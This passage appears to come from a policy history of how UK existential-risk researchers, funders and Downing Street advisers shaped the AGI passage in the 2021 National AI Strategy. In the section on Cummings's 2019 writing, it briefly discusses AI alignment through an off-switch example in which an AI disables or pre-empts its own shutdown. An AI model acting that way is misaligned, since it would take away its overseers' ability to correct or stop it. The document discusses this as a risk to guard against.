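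Nobody knew how long there was to prepare. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) cited an unnamed survey of hundreds of scientists whose median date for human-level AI was 2040. In the meantime, researchers had to invent reliable methods of alignment, and the government had to hire people who could understand them. Governments often improve safety rules after an accident, but they could not do this after an extinction. The Cambridge centre's submission to the same inquiry, *Written evidence (RSK0063)* by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, pointed out that any response has to come before the loss is irreversible.

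The researchers also thought that governments routinely neglect unlikely disasters, and Covid-19 had given them a good example. Before the pandemic, the government's National Risk Register estimated that a new infectious disease could kill up to 100 people, and its plan for pandemic flu did not include a lockdown. Officials added volcanic ash to their risk assessment only in 2012, after two Icelandic eruptions, although evidence of the danger dated from the 1700s. UnHerd (2021) noted in a sympathetic article that a disaster with a 1% chance each year will probably happen in your lifetime. Over 80 years the chance is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%.

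Ord costed his main plan at £8.26m a year, while *Future Proof* put the cost of Covid-19 to Britain at over £300bn in 2020 alone. On these figures, the plan would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of such a loss by about 0.003 percentage points (£8.26m ÷ £300bn). This is a strong argument for spending a little more on preparing for disasters in general, but a weaker one for AI, because nobody could show that a new government office would reduce the danger from AI by even that much.

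Treasury rules made long-term spending look less worthwhile. The Treasury discounts future costs and benefits by 3.5% a year, so £1m of damage avoided 30 years from now counts as about £356,000 today. The researchers wanted a lower rate that did not treat harm as less important just because it came later.

Some advocates of preparing for extreme risks also had a moral reason. *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), a collection of essays with a foreword by Ord, sets out longtermism, the philosophy that protecting future generations is particularly important. In a statement from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, called future generations "the ultimate unrepresented constituency". But the case for action did not depend on this philosophy. If Ord was even roughly right, the danger was large enough to matter to people already alive. *Future Proof*,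 which he co-wrote, is mostly about national security and insurance.

### Four linked organisations

Four organisations made most of the case in Britain, and several people belonged to more than one of them.

| Organisation | What it did | Links to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford | Academic research on humanity's long-term prospects | Ord was a lead author of *Future Proof*; his colleague Cassidy Nelson sat on the think tank's board |
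| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | Academic research on threats of extinction or the collapse of civilisation | Rees, its co-founder, sponsored the parliamentary group |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), Westminster | A think tank that turned research into advice for officials | Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who ran it, were CSER affiliates |
| All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations | Events, research and campaigns for MPs and peers | Sam Hilton, who helped run it, was a CSER affiliate and contributed to *Future Proof* |

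All-party parliamentary groups are cross-party groups of MPs and peers with a shared interest, and they have no formal powers or public funding. Two Cambridge students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, founded this one in autumn 2017, according to *A little bit of funding goes a long way* (Hilton, 2021). CSER supported it and hosted its staff. By June 2021 it had 108 members, mostly Labour and Conservative.

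Much of the money came from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations was cheap to run, spending about £38,000 in the 15 months to May 2020. It named four funders: the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Over the next 13 months it spent £63,500, according to *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* (Brian and Hilton, 2021).

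The think tank, previously called Alpenglow, had far more. Its main known donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and CSER. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,013,000 from Tallinn for the think tank and $478,000 for a collaboration between FHI and the Berkeley charity. The fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) adds $885,000 for the think tank, with a warning that some of the listed grants might not go ahead. By June 2022 the think tank had received over $2.8m through the fund, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*.

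### How they gained access

Several of these people already knew how government worked. Mercer had worked in public affairs and then as an adviser and speechwriter in the international development secretary's office, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Angus Mercer*. Dannreuther had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office, and Ord had advised the Prime Minister's office. Hilton had spent five years as a civil service policy adviser, according to the APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *About* describes the centre's role as giving government the "extra hands" it needs, which busy officials may find more useful than another campaign.

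The Lords inquiry shows how the network operated. The parliamentary group, working with Rees and 16 other members, asked the House of Lords for a committee on how Britain prepares for future risks, and the Lords agreed in 2020. Ord, Hilton and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) then submitted evidence to the committee. Between May and September 2021, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER also discussed extreme risks with the minister Penny Mordaunt and the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team, according to the centre's *CSER Report May* (2022).

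It is harder to tell how much this access achieved. In March 2021 the government promised to review how it assessed risks. Brian and Hilton credited the parliamentary group with 85% of the outside work that led to this promise, and thought there was a one-in-three chance that the government would have made it anyway. In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, Hilton, writing as weeatquince (2025), reduced the 85% to 50% because CLTR and others had also pressed for the changes. These are the group's estimates of its own influence, and they concern risk planning in general rather than AI.

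### A 2019 draft based on nuclear safety

CSER gave evidence on AI to the Lords committee that reported in 2018. *A policy professional's perspective on preventing TAI risks*, an unfinished paper from 2019, contains proposals aimed specifically at the most extreme risks. TAI is transformative AI, which could rapidly and radically change human welfare or power. The author wrote the paper before moving into future-generations advocacy and later posted it online with comments from 2022, so the public did not see it until after the National AI Strategy was published.

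The author asked what the AI equivalent of Britain's nuclear safety measures would be. AI laboratories would share cases of systems behaving unexpectedly, as nuclear operators share reports of serious faults internationally. An independent expert body would regulate the technology industry, much as the Office for Nuclear Regulation oversees reactors. Staff at companies such as DeepMind might need security clearances. The National Risk Register covered only events with at least a 1-in-20,000 chance of happening within five years, so the author wanted officials to look at least 20 years ahead. If they found a risk from transformative AI, one secretary of state, probably at DCMS, would be responsible for it.

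The author admitted that experts did not agree on the scale of the danger, and that without more agreement it was "not clear" a government should formally recognise it. By 2022 the author also thought that public money for AI safety research might help companies build more powerful systems, and that governments perhaps did not need to acknowledge existential risk from AI explicitly. On this view, it mattered more to design ordinary AI regulation that would still work if the dangers became extreme than to mention AGI in a strategy.

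### The evidence to the Lords

Ord's evidence was more concrete. He wanted £570,000 a year for six experts to track progress in AI, and £1.62m to bring technical specialists into government, including 16 new posts. He also wanted public funding for safety research on alignment, robustness, assurance, and interpretability (working out what is happening inside a trained model). UKRI already supported work close to the last three.

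Avin and colleagues focused on how societies become vulnerable and gave the Lords no probabilities. They advised asking three questions about any extreme risk: which vital system it could damage, how the damage could spread around the world, and why people might fail to stop it. For AI, officials might ask which power grids rely on similar software, whether one fault could disable them all, and whether competition is pushing companies to release unsafe products.

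They recommended regular horizon scanning across different kinds of risk, and risk assessments from the earliest stage of developing or buying new technology. They wanted auditors and academics to have the resources to hold developers accountable. They also thought Britain could lead international efforts to limit military AI, especially where it might affect nuclear weapons.

### *Future Proof*

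*Future Proof* came out in June 2021 with three lead authors and eight other contributors. It concentrated on AI and biological threats because policymakers already paid more attention to climate change and nuclear weapons. Jess Whittlestone of CSER, Markus Anderljung of FHI and Jade Leung, who worked at OpenAI and sat on CLTR's board, wrote the AI chapter. They rated the government's attention to AI as amber, meaning limited, and praised the government for creating the Office for AI, the AI Council and the CDEI.

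Ord and colleagues divided the risks from AI into misuse, accidents, and structural changes such as mass unemployment or a concentration of power in a few companies. They also saw human-level AI that did not share human goals as a danger.

| Proposal | How it would work | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor progress | Measure AI's abilities and effects, through a new body or an expanded CDEI programme | £600,000 |
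| Bring in technical experts | Place specialists in Parliament and the civil service, as the TechCongress scheme does in the US; create posts in key departments | £1.5m |
| Provide computing power | Give free or subsidised computing to researchers working on AI safety, alignment or socially beneficial uses | About £35m |
| Fund safety research | Support work on alignment, robustness, interpretability and assurance | Not costed |
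| Stress-test AI systems | Look for flaws from development until retirement, partly by having friendly hackers attack the systems | £200,000 |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command | Commit Britain to this and persuade other countries to do the same | Not costed |
| Redefine autonomous weapons | Replace a Ministry of Defence definition that no existing system could meet | Not costed |
| Regulate military software | Create a Defence Software Safety Authority | £5m |
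| Make someone responsible for extreme risks | Appoint a Chief Risk Officer, with departmental units and an independent institute | £8.3m, for all extreme risks |

The costed items total about £51m a year, but this probably counts some money twice. The £8.3m matches Ord's earlier total of £8.26m, which already included £2.19m for monitoring AI and hiring experts. Computing was by far the largest item, and one year would have cost slightly more than UKRI's whole Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. The authors argued that only companies could afford the computing behind many recent breakthroughs, so academics could neither study such systems properly nor check what the companies said about them.

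Many of the proposals would also have appealed to people with other priorities. Cheap computing might keep scientists in British universities, and technical experts could help departments use AI as well as guard against its risks. This made the proposals easier to accept, but it also meant ministers could adopt several of them without taking a view on AGI. Ord and colleagues asked the government to include extreme risks in its "upcoming AI strategy", though people still disagree about whether they influenced its wording.

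The press was friendly. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended the report as required reading for world leaders.

### Who would be responsible for AI risk

The AI Council and the Office for AI had no power to make departments prepare for anything. Ord's answer was "three lines of defence", a structure that banks and other companies use. In a bank, the people who lend or trade manage their own risks, a separate risk department checks them, and auditors check both. Ord wanted the same arrangement for government, and in his evidence to the Lords it would have worked like this for AI:

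1. An AI Risk Unit in BEIS would manage the risk from day to day. It would have three officials, cost £260,000 a year, and work on tracking progress, safety research and technical expertise.
2. A new Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks would check that BEIS was managing the risk properly. The adviser would have an office of ten people, including one who worked on AI policy with the BEIS unit.
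3. A National Extreme Risks Institute, legally independent of government, would audit the work and recommend improvements. One of its 13 staff would be an AI expert.

Suppose the BEIS unit found that AI companies were advancing much faster than expected. It would warn its minister and draft a plan. The deputy adviser's office would judge whether the plan was good enough and, if not, press the department to improve it. The institute could criticise both, and its staff would not depend on either for promotion. According to the Cambridge research that Ord cited, the existing system had no set process for checking whether departments' plans were adequate.

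*Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk* (Ord, 2021), a later version of the plan, proposed a Chief Risk Officer instead of the deputy adviser, who could assign a risk to a particular minister and hold that minister to account.

The AI unit looks weak. Besides its head, it would have had one official to coordinate with the central risk office and another to coordinate with the rest of BEIS, but no dedicated AI scientist. BEIS was also trying to help the AI industry grow, so it might have been reluctant to warn about AI risks. The second and third lines of defence were meant to correct for this bias, but they would have had only two AI specialists between them.

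*Future Proof* kept the three lines but used a unit for the electricity grid as its example. It asked the government to work out which department should own each risk, and mentioned Ord's original eight units only in a footnote. It clearly asked for a Chief Risk Officer, but did not ask for a particular department to take charge of AI risk.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection was that these risks were speculative. The Lords AI committee had been sceptical in 2018, and Ord's one-in-ten estimate was a personal judgement about a technology that did not exist. The researchers replied that uncertainty was a reason to monitor AI more closely. Even if Ord's estimate was ten times too high, there would still be a 1% chance of catastrophe within a century, which is high for a risk that almost nobody in government was responsible for. This is a good defence of the cheaper proposals,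 such as monitoring and hiring experts, which would have been useful even if AGI never arrived. It is a weaker defence of spending on alignment, because researchers could not yet test their methods on the systems they feared.

A second concern was that talk of extinction would distract ministers from the harm algorithms were already doing to people, such as the students whose A-level grades were lowered the previous summer. The researchers did not think they had to choose between the two. *Future Proof* covers discrimination and unemployment as well as AGI, and Avin and colleagues wanted policies for "both existing and future AI policy issues". Ord and colleagues added that policymakers already often discussed bias and transparency, while very little money went to the full range of risks. But budgets are limited, and the £35m a year for computing was 14 times what the CDEI's chair had said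 he had to spend in 2019, although some of that computing would have gone to medical and environmental research.

The third objection was that a small network had too much access. One donor provided much of the think tank's money, and a few institutions supplied most of the experts. At least three of the seven people who endorsed *Future Proof* in its opening pages had ties to the network: Rees, the CSER visiting researcher Lord Browne, and Wera Hobhouse MP, a vice-chair of the parliamentary group. Ord told the Lords that philanthropists might contribute about £5m to his plan, and that about 20 experts were interested in leading or working in the new bodies. The offer was practical, but it meant that the people who had defined the problem might also help fund and staff the institute that audited the government's response.

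In the network's defence, other groups also lobbied for their own interests, and several AI Council members ran organisations that stood to gain from the council's advice. The parliamentary group was unusually open, publishing its funders, its costs and its failures, including that it had met only 59% of its targets in 2020–21. But openness about funding does not make advice independent. Ministers who heard the same warning from Oxford, Cambridge, a think tank and a group of MPs might reasonably have taken it for four separate opinions, when much of it came from the same few people.

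## The case for frontier science and state capability in Downing Street

Existential-risk researchers mostly had to persuade the government from outside. Dominic Cummings, who had written at length about AGI before taking office, was Boris Johnson's chief adviser from July 2019 to November 2020. He and the scientists he brought into Downing Street shared some of the researchers' fears, but above all they wanted a state that could understand advanced science for itself and fund more of it.

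### Why the Prime Minister needed scientists

Cummings cared who owned AI because he expected it to help decide which countries would be rich and powerful. Supporters of the growth view, by contrast, thought Britain could benefit from systems built by foreign companies. In a 2019 blog post, *On the referendum #31*, Cummings complained that Whitehall had let Google buy DeepMind cheaply without understanding its significance. He warned that countries unable to tax the leading AI firms might sink to "a sort of colony status".

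His colleague James Phillips, a neuroscientist, doubted that British science was as strong as ministers liked to think. The usual claim was that Britain produced 13% of the most-cited 1% of papers. When Phillips and his colleagues looked only at the top 100 papers over ten years, the British share was 3% to 5%, he said in Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*. He admitted the measure had many problems.

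The advisers also thought that officials who could not understand a technology would miss its dangers. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dominic Cummings*, Cummings described a biosecurity meeting he called in summer 2020. Officials told him that the things he feared were impossible or ten years away. He then turned to a young neuroscientist called James, evidently Phillips, who said he had done nearly all of them himself in a laboratory in the previous two or three years.

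Phillips's own example was Covid testing. In spring 2020 British rules allowed only PCR tests, or tests at least as sensitive, because PCR misses very few infections. Phillips argued that speed and scale mattered too. If 1,000 people are infected, a test that catches 99% of cases but reaches only 100 of them finds 99, while a test that catches 50% and reaches all of them finds 500. His team had developed this argument by April, but the officials in charge could not judge it and deferred to international guidance. In July Cummings asked Phillips to write it out in 20 pages and put it to the Chief Scientific Adviser, Patrick Vallance, and other experts, who agreed.

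This is a good argument for having a few scientists near the Prime Minister, although it comes from the people who won the dispute, and a test that misses half of all infections also falsely reassures many infected people. The argument is harder to apply to AGI. Experts could check Phillips's reasoning about tests in one meeting, but they disagreed about whether AGI was ten or 80 years away. A scientist in No 10 could have told Johnson that the question was serious, but could not have answered it.

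### What Cummings wrote about AGI

The 2019 post opens with Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone video. Six people started it, none of them AI experts, and military analysts were using the first software about six months later. The team brought in outside specialists, had people label more than 150,000 images by hand, and kept revising the software as analysts tried it. Cummings concluded that poor management held governments back more than a lack of technology did. He admired the management of the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear bomb, and wondered how to run a similar project "for safe AGI".

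He cited nuclear weapons as a warning. American missile sites had poor security, false alarms had nearly started wars, and luck had prevented disaster several times. If leaders neglected a danger they had known about for decades, he saw little reason to trust them with a new one. He also feared that adding AI to nuclear systems would make crises faster and more confusing.

Cummings treated the date of AGI as uncertain. He cited Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, and two physicists who would sooner bet on 50 to 80 years. He thought the uncertainty was a reason to be careful, since even brilliant researchers had misjudged their own fields. Enrico Fermi, for example, was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one.

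Cummings's account of alignment came mostly from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the few people then working on the problem. Yudkowsky's example was an off switch. The system must let people press the switch, and must not disable it or press it first. Cummings then raised a dilemma about secrecy. Secret, centralised projects leak, and he assumed that China and Russia had already hacked DeepMind. Open projects are often safer in ordinary computing, because many outsiders find and fix faults, but this takes trial and error, and with AGI there might be no second try.

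He also expected an expensive race. OpenAI had found that the computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.5 months. Another analyst estimated that a country might spend at most around $200bn on one AI experiment, based on the cost of the Manhattan Project, about 1% of American GDP. Cummings thought a frightened government would spend as it had at the height of the Cold War, at least five to eight times that amount, or $1tn to $1.6tn.

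He was much vaguer about what to do. He wanted more resources for reducing the risks, leaders who worked differently, a new global institution and a public campaign to overcome politicians' resistance. He promised to describe a specific project later. He called himself "extremely non-expert" and, unlike Ord two years afterwards, did not estimate costs or say which part of government should do the work. Still, the post is strong evidence that Johnson's future chief adviser understood why people feared non-aligned AGI at a time when, in his view, almost nobody in government took the subject seriously.

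### Johnson at the United Nations

Johnson raised the dangers of technology in his first speech to the UN General Assembly as Prime Minister, on 24 September 2019. In *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*, Johnson (2019) described technology as a "gathering force" that nobody could ignore and asked whether robots would care for the elderly or turn out to be "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future". Verdict, a technology magazine, took his main point to be that governments must make technology work for everyone. Warren, in *UK prime minister warns of Google influence and 'pink-eyed terminators'*, reports that Johnson also warned about Google's influence and said London would host a summit on the design of emerging technologies.

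The speech got attention mostly for its oddness. AP's *Johnson* listed the terminators alongside "terrifying limbless chickens" and a fridge that would beep for more cheese. Hours before the speech, a British court had ruled that Johnson acted illegally when he suspended Parliament.

Johnson was evidently happy to mention the end of humanity in front of world leaders, but this hardly shows that he had thought about alignment, since a terminator is a machine built to kill rather than one that has learned the wrong goal. Cummings had complained earlier that year that "endless pictures of the Terminator" dominated the media debate about AI.

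### The advisers

On 2 January 2020 Cummings advertised on his blog for data scientists, mathematicians, physicists, project managers and "weirdos and misfits with odd skills". Naughton, in *Cummings*, called the advert the wackiest government job proposal since Caligula made his horse a consul. Cummings wanted to improve the government's performance and make himself "largely redundant" within a year, according to Computing's *Downing Street to hire data scientists, project managers*. He warned applicants that he would dismiss them within weeks if they did not fit.

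| Adviser | Background | Role | Time in No 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominic Cummings | Director of the Vote Leave campaign | Chief adviser to the Prime Minister | July 2019 to November 2020 |
| Ben Warner | Data scientist who had worked on the Leave campaign | Special adviser on data and digital technology | From December 2019 |
| James Phillips | Neuroscientist | Special adviser on science and technology | From April 2020 |
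| Logan Graham | Machine-learning researcher | Special adviser on AI, research funding, technology security and data | July 2020 to July 2022 |
| Laura Gilbert | Data scientist | Director of 10DS, the Prime Minister's data science team | From September 2020 |

Phillips already knew Cummings through a network of people interested in how the best American research agencies had worked. He joined the Policy Unit, where six or seven leads each cover a subject such as health or defence for the Prime Minister. He thought he was its first lead on science and technology. Warner's first task was to link the data that departments held on households, including income, education, health and crime.

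Graham was probably the adviser best able to follow the technical arguments about AGI. He lists an Oxford doctorate on interpretability and causality in machine learning, and a 2020 paper with Miles Brundage and others on how to support claims about AI systems with verifiable evidence. His brief in No 10 included £55bn of research funding, and he says he wrote the National AI Strategy. In November 2022, four months after leaving, he joined the American company Anthropic to lead a team that tests whether advanced AI models could threaten national security.

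### What AI researchers told No 10

Phillips has given the most direct account of alarm about AI inside Downing Street. In *Mind games* (The Spectator, 2023), he wrote that his team often spoke to leading AI researchers and grew increasingly concerned. By his account, researchers at technology companies believed they were much closer to superintelligent AI than anyone was saying in public, and some were frightened. They did not know how to control the technology and could not understand or predict some of what their systems were doing.

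He published this account on 28 October 2023 in an article calling for regulation, eleven months after ChatGPT came out and days before the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. That June he had also co-written *A New National Purpose*, a report on AI for Tony Blair and William Hague (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023). He did not date the conversations or name the researchers, so it is unclear whether No 10 heard the warnings before or after the National AI Strategy came out. The account is plausible, because Cummings had similar worries in 2019, but after ChatGPT he may have remembered the warnings as clearer than they were.

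Contacts with DeepMind are harder to trace. Phillips described the company's goals and its co-founder's forecasts, but did not say that its staff had spoken to his team. Google, DeepMind's owner, attended a meeting that Cummings held with 22 technology companies in March 2020, but the meeting was about Covid. Graham arranged meetings with the heads of some of the largest technology companies, but did not record the subjects. DeepMind's better-documented links to government were through the Office for AI, which Demis Hassabis advised, and the AI Council, which had DeepMind executives as members.

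### 10DS

Warner set up 10DS in 2020 to make Downing Street "a more intelligent customer" of technology, data and analytics, he told Government Transformation's *Permission to go*. Graham calls himself its founding data scientist, and LSE's *Dr Laura Gilbert* lists Gilbert as its founding director. The plan included data engineers, data scientists and a "skunkworks", a small team with freedom to experiment. In February 2021, three months after Cummings left, the unit was hiring for work on subjects such as the HS2 railway and net zero, according to Guido Fawkes' *No 10 to beef up Cummings's data unit* (2021). That November, ADR UK (2021) announced two research fellows who would spend a year analysing linked government datasets with the team.

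10DS's *10 Data Science* gives the team's remit as radically improving how data, analysis and evidence inform key decisions. Gould's ministerial answer, *10 Downing Street* (2024), adds predictive models and tracking whether departments deliver. The team used AI and data science to study other subjects, and its purpose did not include AI safety or watching for dangerous AI. Its staff could still raise long-term questions, as Graham may have done when he spoke to the AI Council in December 2020.

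### ARIA

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was an older ambition. Its model was ARPA, the American agency that funded the forerunner of the internet, and Cummings made creating a British version one of his four conditions for joining Johnson in 2019. In that year's manifesto, the Conservatives promised £800m for a "high-risk, high-reward" research agency. Phillips found the phrase very useful because he could reply that the country had voted for risk whenever an official objected that the plan was risky.

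Most new public bodies start with a business case that details years of work, but ARIA's specified almost none of it. The government would appoint a board and find exceptional leaders, who would choose their own programmes, staff and procurement methods. ARPA's director had once approved about $1m for its computer network after a 20-minute conversation, and the advisers removed rules that would have stopped ARIA from moving as fast. As a safeguard, a secretary of state can close the agency after ten years without new legislation.

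Labour wanted ministers to give ARIA a mission. Phillips answered that nobody could have told ARPA in the 1950s to create the personal computing industry, and that UKRI could already fund research when ministers knew what they wanted. ARIA therefore had no duty to work on AI safety or any other subject, though its leaders could choose to. In the manifesto, "high-risk" meant research that might well fail, not research into dangers.

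### The science council and strategy office

Johnson created two more bodies after Cummings left. *The UK as a science and technology superpower* (2021), a letter sent to him on 14 June, called for sustained investment so that Britain could become one by 2030. A week later he announced a National Science and Technology Council, which he would chair, and an Office for Science and Technology Strategy in the Cabinet Office, which Vallance would lead, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Prime Minister's plans to make the UK a global science superpower* (2021). The government also confirmed that it wanted to raise public research spending from £14.9bn to £22bn a year by 2024–25, according to Times Higher Education's *PM to lead council setting 'strategic direction' for UK science*.

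One of the office's first tasks was to review the "technology bets" that Britain should back, according to the website of Mims Davies, a Conservative MP. Its remit came closer to AI safety than those of 10DS and ARIA. In a 2022 Civil Service blog post, *UK's quest to be a global science superpower*, officials wrote about identifying both the risks and the opportunities of emerging technologies. But the two bodies' shared purpose was to use science for "strategic advantage" and the benefit of society. AGI would have had to compete for attention with every other technology. RUSI's *The UK as a 'Global Science Superpower'* warned that the new structures risked "promising plenty but delivering little".

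### Interest in AGI and action on it

Cummings wore an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day in No 10 to signal that people should pay attention to the company. He told Patel that others saw this as extremely eccentric. He was interested in AGI unusually early, but he did more about other dangers. In 2020 he spent a lot of time in bunkers, questioning officials about the safety of Britain's nuclear weapons, and he organised the biosecurity meeting. On AI, he said there "just hasn't been a focus". He believed that Britain's intelligence agencies could find out who ran China's most advanced AI projects, but he said that politicians would not ask them to, and he did not suggest that Johnson had.

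Covid is a partial excuse, since Phillips had come to reform science funding and spent much of his first year on the pandemic. But the advisers still designed ARIA, at meetings held twice a week in the Cabinet Room. Hiring a few experts to track progress in AI, as Ord later proposed, would have been much less work. The most visible reference to AGI in government policy, the passage in the National AI Strategy, appeared ten months after Cummings left, while Graham was still the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

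### Whether the project left anything behind

Critics thought Cummings was better at describing a new kind of government than at building one, and a former government adviser called him "a bit of a fraud". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Dominic Cummings wasted the greatest opportunity of his life* (2020), which draws on interviews with 17 contractors, former government employees and members of his team, argued that the pandemic was his perfect chance to show what data could do, and that he had fallen back on management consultants. In October 2020 the contact-tracing service temporarily lost more than 10,000 cases because it used Excel spreadsheets, months after No 10 was warned about them.

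Some doubts were about the method. Tennison (2020), a data specialist, saw an insular team that expected to impose its ideas from the centre by "genius, personality and authority". Prospect's *A Silicon Valley-style disruptor?* welcomed more scientists in government but predicted that running it from Downing Street would be much tougher. Bourne, a free-market critic, thought Cummings expected too much from hiring brilliant people. Lloyd's *A No10 data science unit could create more problems than it solves* pointed out that much government data was poor or stuck in old IT systems, which a small team could not fix. Lloyd also found it unnerving that the information pack for 10DS applicants did not mention ethics.

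Cummings replied that other people had dismantled his work. He told Patel that Johnson ended most of the new task forces on science, planning and growth in 2021, and that the Treasury stopped sharing its spreadsheets with No 10 within about three hours of his departure. If so, this partly supports his critics, because a reform that ends when one adviser leaves was not secure. In the Statecraft interview, Phillips recommended that special advisers arrange their work so that it continues if they suddenly leave.

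ARIA and 10DS passed that test. ARIA had a basis in law, and Vallance, who helped to set it up, sat on its board and later became Labour's science minister. Cummings claimed in a City Journal conversation in November 2024 that the Cabinet Office was destroying 10DS and pushing its people out. But the team was still working in 2026, when *Rewiring the State* (Mulgrew, 2026) described how it recruited outside engineers and used a framework for testing autonomous AI agents. Its fellowship had grown from a pilot of about eight people. The Bureau was too harsh about recruitment as well. Its reporters wrote that the only tangible result of the "weirdos and misfits" advertisement was two men No 10 hired and quickly fired, but Phillips came in through the same recruitment drive and helped to create ARIA.

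The critics have a stronger case on AGI. Cummings had warned in 2019 that hardly anyone in government was thinking about it, and none of the new bodies was specifically assigned to do so. But his project did leave a few scientists in Downing Street who took the subject seriously, and at least one of them was advising the Prime Minister on AI while officials drafted the national strategy.

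## What the 2021 National AI Strategy said

The National AI Strategy, which the UK government published on 22 September 2021, had to combine four views of what AI policy was for into one plan. It was based on three assumptions about the next ten years. The first was that progress in AI would depend on people, data, computing power and finance, and that countries would compete hard for all four. The second was that AI would become normal in much of the economy, but that some regions and industries would miss out unless the government acted. The third was that regulation would have to keep pace with a quickly changing technology.

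Each assumption led to one of the plan's three "pillars": investing in the long-term needs of AI, spreading the benefits to every sector and region, and governing AI effectively. If the plan worked, Britain would make and sell more AI discoveries, gain as much economic growth from AI as possible, and have the world's "most trusted and pro-innovation" way of governing it. The assumptions covered what AI developers needed and where people would use AI, but not how capable it might become.

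### The three pillars

| Pillar | Pages | Actions in the summary table | Main subjects | Views it mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Long-term investment | 18 | 17 | Skills, research, data, computing, finance, trade | Growth; frontier science |
| 2. All sectors and regions | 10 | 10 | Business adoption, health, net zero, government buying, defence | Growth; state capability |
| 3. Effective governance | 12 | 12 | Regulation, technical standards, AI assurance, long-term risk | Public trust; extreme risks |

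The 2021 strategy gave the most space to growth, because growth shaped most of the first two pillars. It gave about 11 pages to public trust and less than two to long-term risk, counting a passage in the introduction. Two of the 39 actions in the summary table concerned long-term risk.

The investment pillar extended the Sector Deal. Employers had advertised more than 110,000 AI and data science jobs in 2020, and 69% of vacancies were hard to fill. The government planned new visas, including one for graduates of the world's top universities who did not yet have a job offer. Finance looked healthier, as British firms that made or adopted AI had raised £1.78bn in 2020, more than three times the French total. But the AI Council thought companies struggled to raise money after the start-up stage.

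Computing was a bigger worry. A government review had suggested that Britain was behind the United States, China, Japan and Germany, and ministers accepted that the gap in computing between large companies and academic researchers was growing. *Future Proof* had asked for free or cheap computing for researchers, but the government promised only to study how much computing the country needed.

Parts of this pillar are close to what Dominic Cummings and his colleagues had wanted. The government wrote that a few "luminary talents" and their trainees had produced a disproportionate share of recent breakthroughs, and it promised funding for high-risk ideas. In the introduction, it predicted a shift in global power and named the United States and China as the existing superpowers, whereas the Sector Deal had presented neither as a rival.

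For the second pillar, the government used a survey by the accounting firm EY that found 27% of British organisations had adopted AI, 38% were planning or testing it, and 33% had no plans to adopt it. According to the government's launch press release, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, the Office for AI and UKRI would run a programme for industries that used little AI but had a lot to gain from it, such as energy and farming.

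The government also wanted to be a better customer for AI. Its example was a Ministry of Defence trial of an American start-up's software for managing electricity. Early tests suggested savings of at least 25%. The government applied that rate to a yearly bill of £203.6m to estimate savings of £50.9m, which is a lot to conclude from a trial, since the software might not save as much at every site. This pillar also covered the Ministry of Defence's forthcoming AI strategy, health and climate change.

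Much of the third pillar was about regulation. Since 2018 ministers had left AI to existing regulators, and they still saw good reasons to do so. Many harms from AI are familiar harms in a new form, so it is hard to say what an AI law should cover. The right rules also depend on how AI is used, because a rule written for medical scans would be little help with credit scores. And regulators could act sooner than the government could agree on rules for every sector. But ministers admitted that separate regulators might contradict one another or leave gaps.

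The Office for AI would compare three main options in a white paper in early 2022: removing rules that held back innovation, keeping the existing system, or adding principles for AI that applied in every sector. Ministers called their approach "pro-innovation", which Ritchie and colleagues regard as a new name for the "agile" regulation of Theresa May's government. None of these options included a regulator for companies developing the most capable systems.

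The strategy also contains a diagram of about 20 results the government hoped for, from higher AI exports to greater public trust. None of them is a lower risk of catastrophe, and the closest is having AI capabilities in Britain that are strong enough to deal with national security issues.

### "The longer term"

The strategy first mentions AGI on page 17, in a short passage headed "The longer term". The passage starts with a reason for doubt: since the 1950s, periods of excitement about AI had repeatedly ended in "AI winters", and the promised breakthroughs had stayed "about 20 years away". In the rest of the passage, the government paired nearly every firm statement about AGI with a cautious one.

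| Subject | Cautious wording | Firm wording |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to believe in it | AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept" | Concern is "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field" |
| What to work on | The "first focus" is on systems that exist today | It is "critical to watch the evolution of the technology" |
| How much it would matter | Other challenges could emerge "much sooner" | "Full AGI" would transform "almost every aspect of life" |
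| What the government owes the public | It must also consider threats "we are already faced with today" | It has a responsibility to look at "extreme risks" from AGI |

The remark about science fiction is the best known of these hedges but probably the least important. The government raised the objection to reject it, citing an article on existential risk and a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell in footnotes. This was a real change from 2018, when the Lords committee called AI's true risks "mundane" and ministers published a Sector Deal that did not mention AGI.

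The "first focus" on existing systems matters more because it sets priorities. It is compatible with the concern about AGI, since existential-risk researchers also wanted action on present harms. But the Office for AI was a small team with a white paper to write, and an official short of time would have understood "first focus" to mean that work on AGI could wait.

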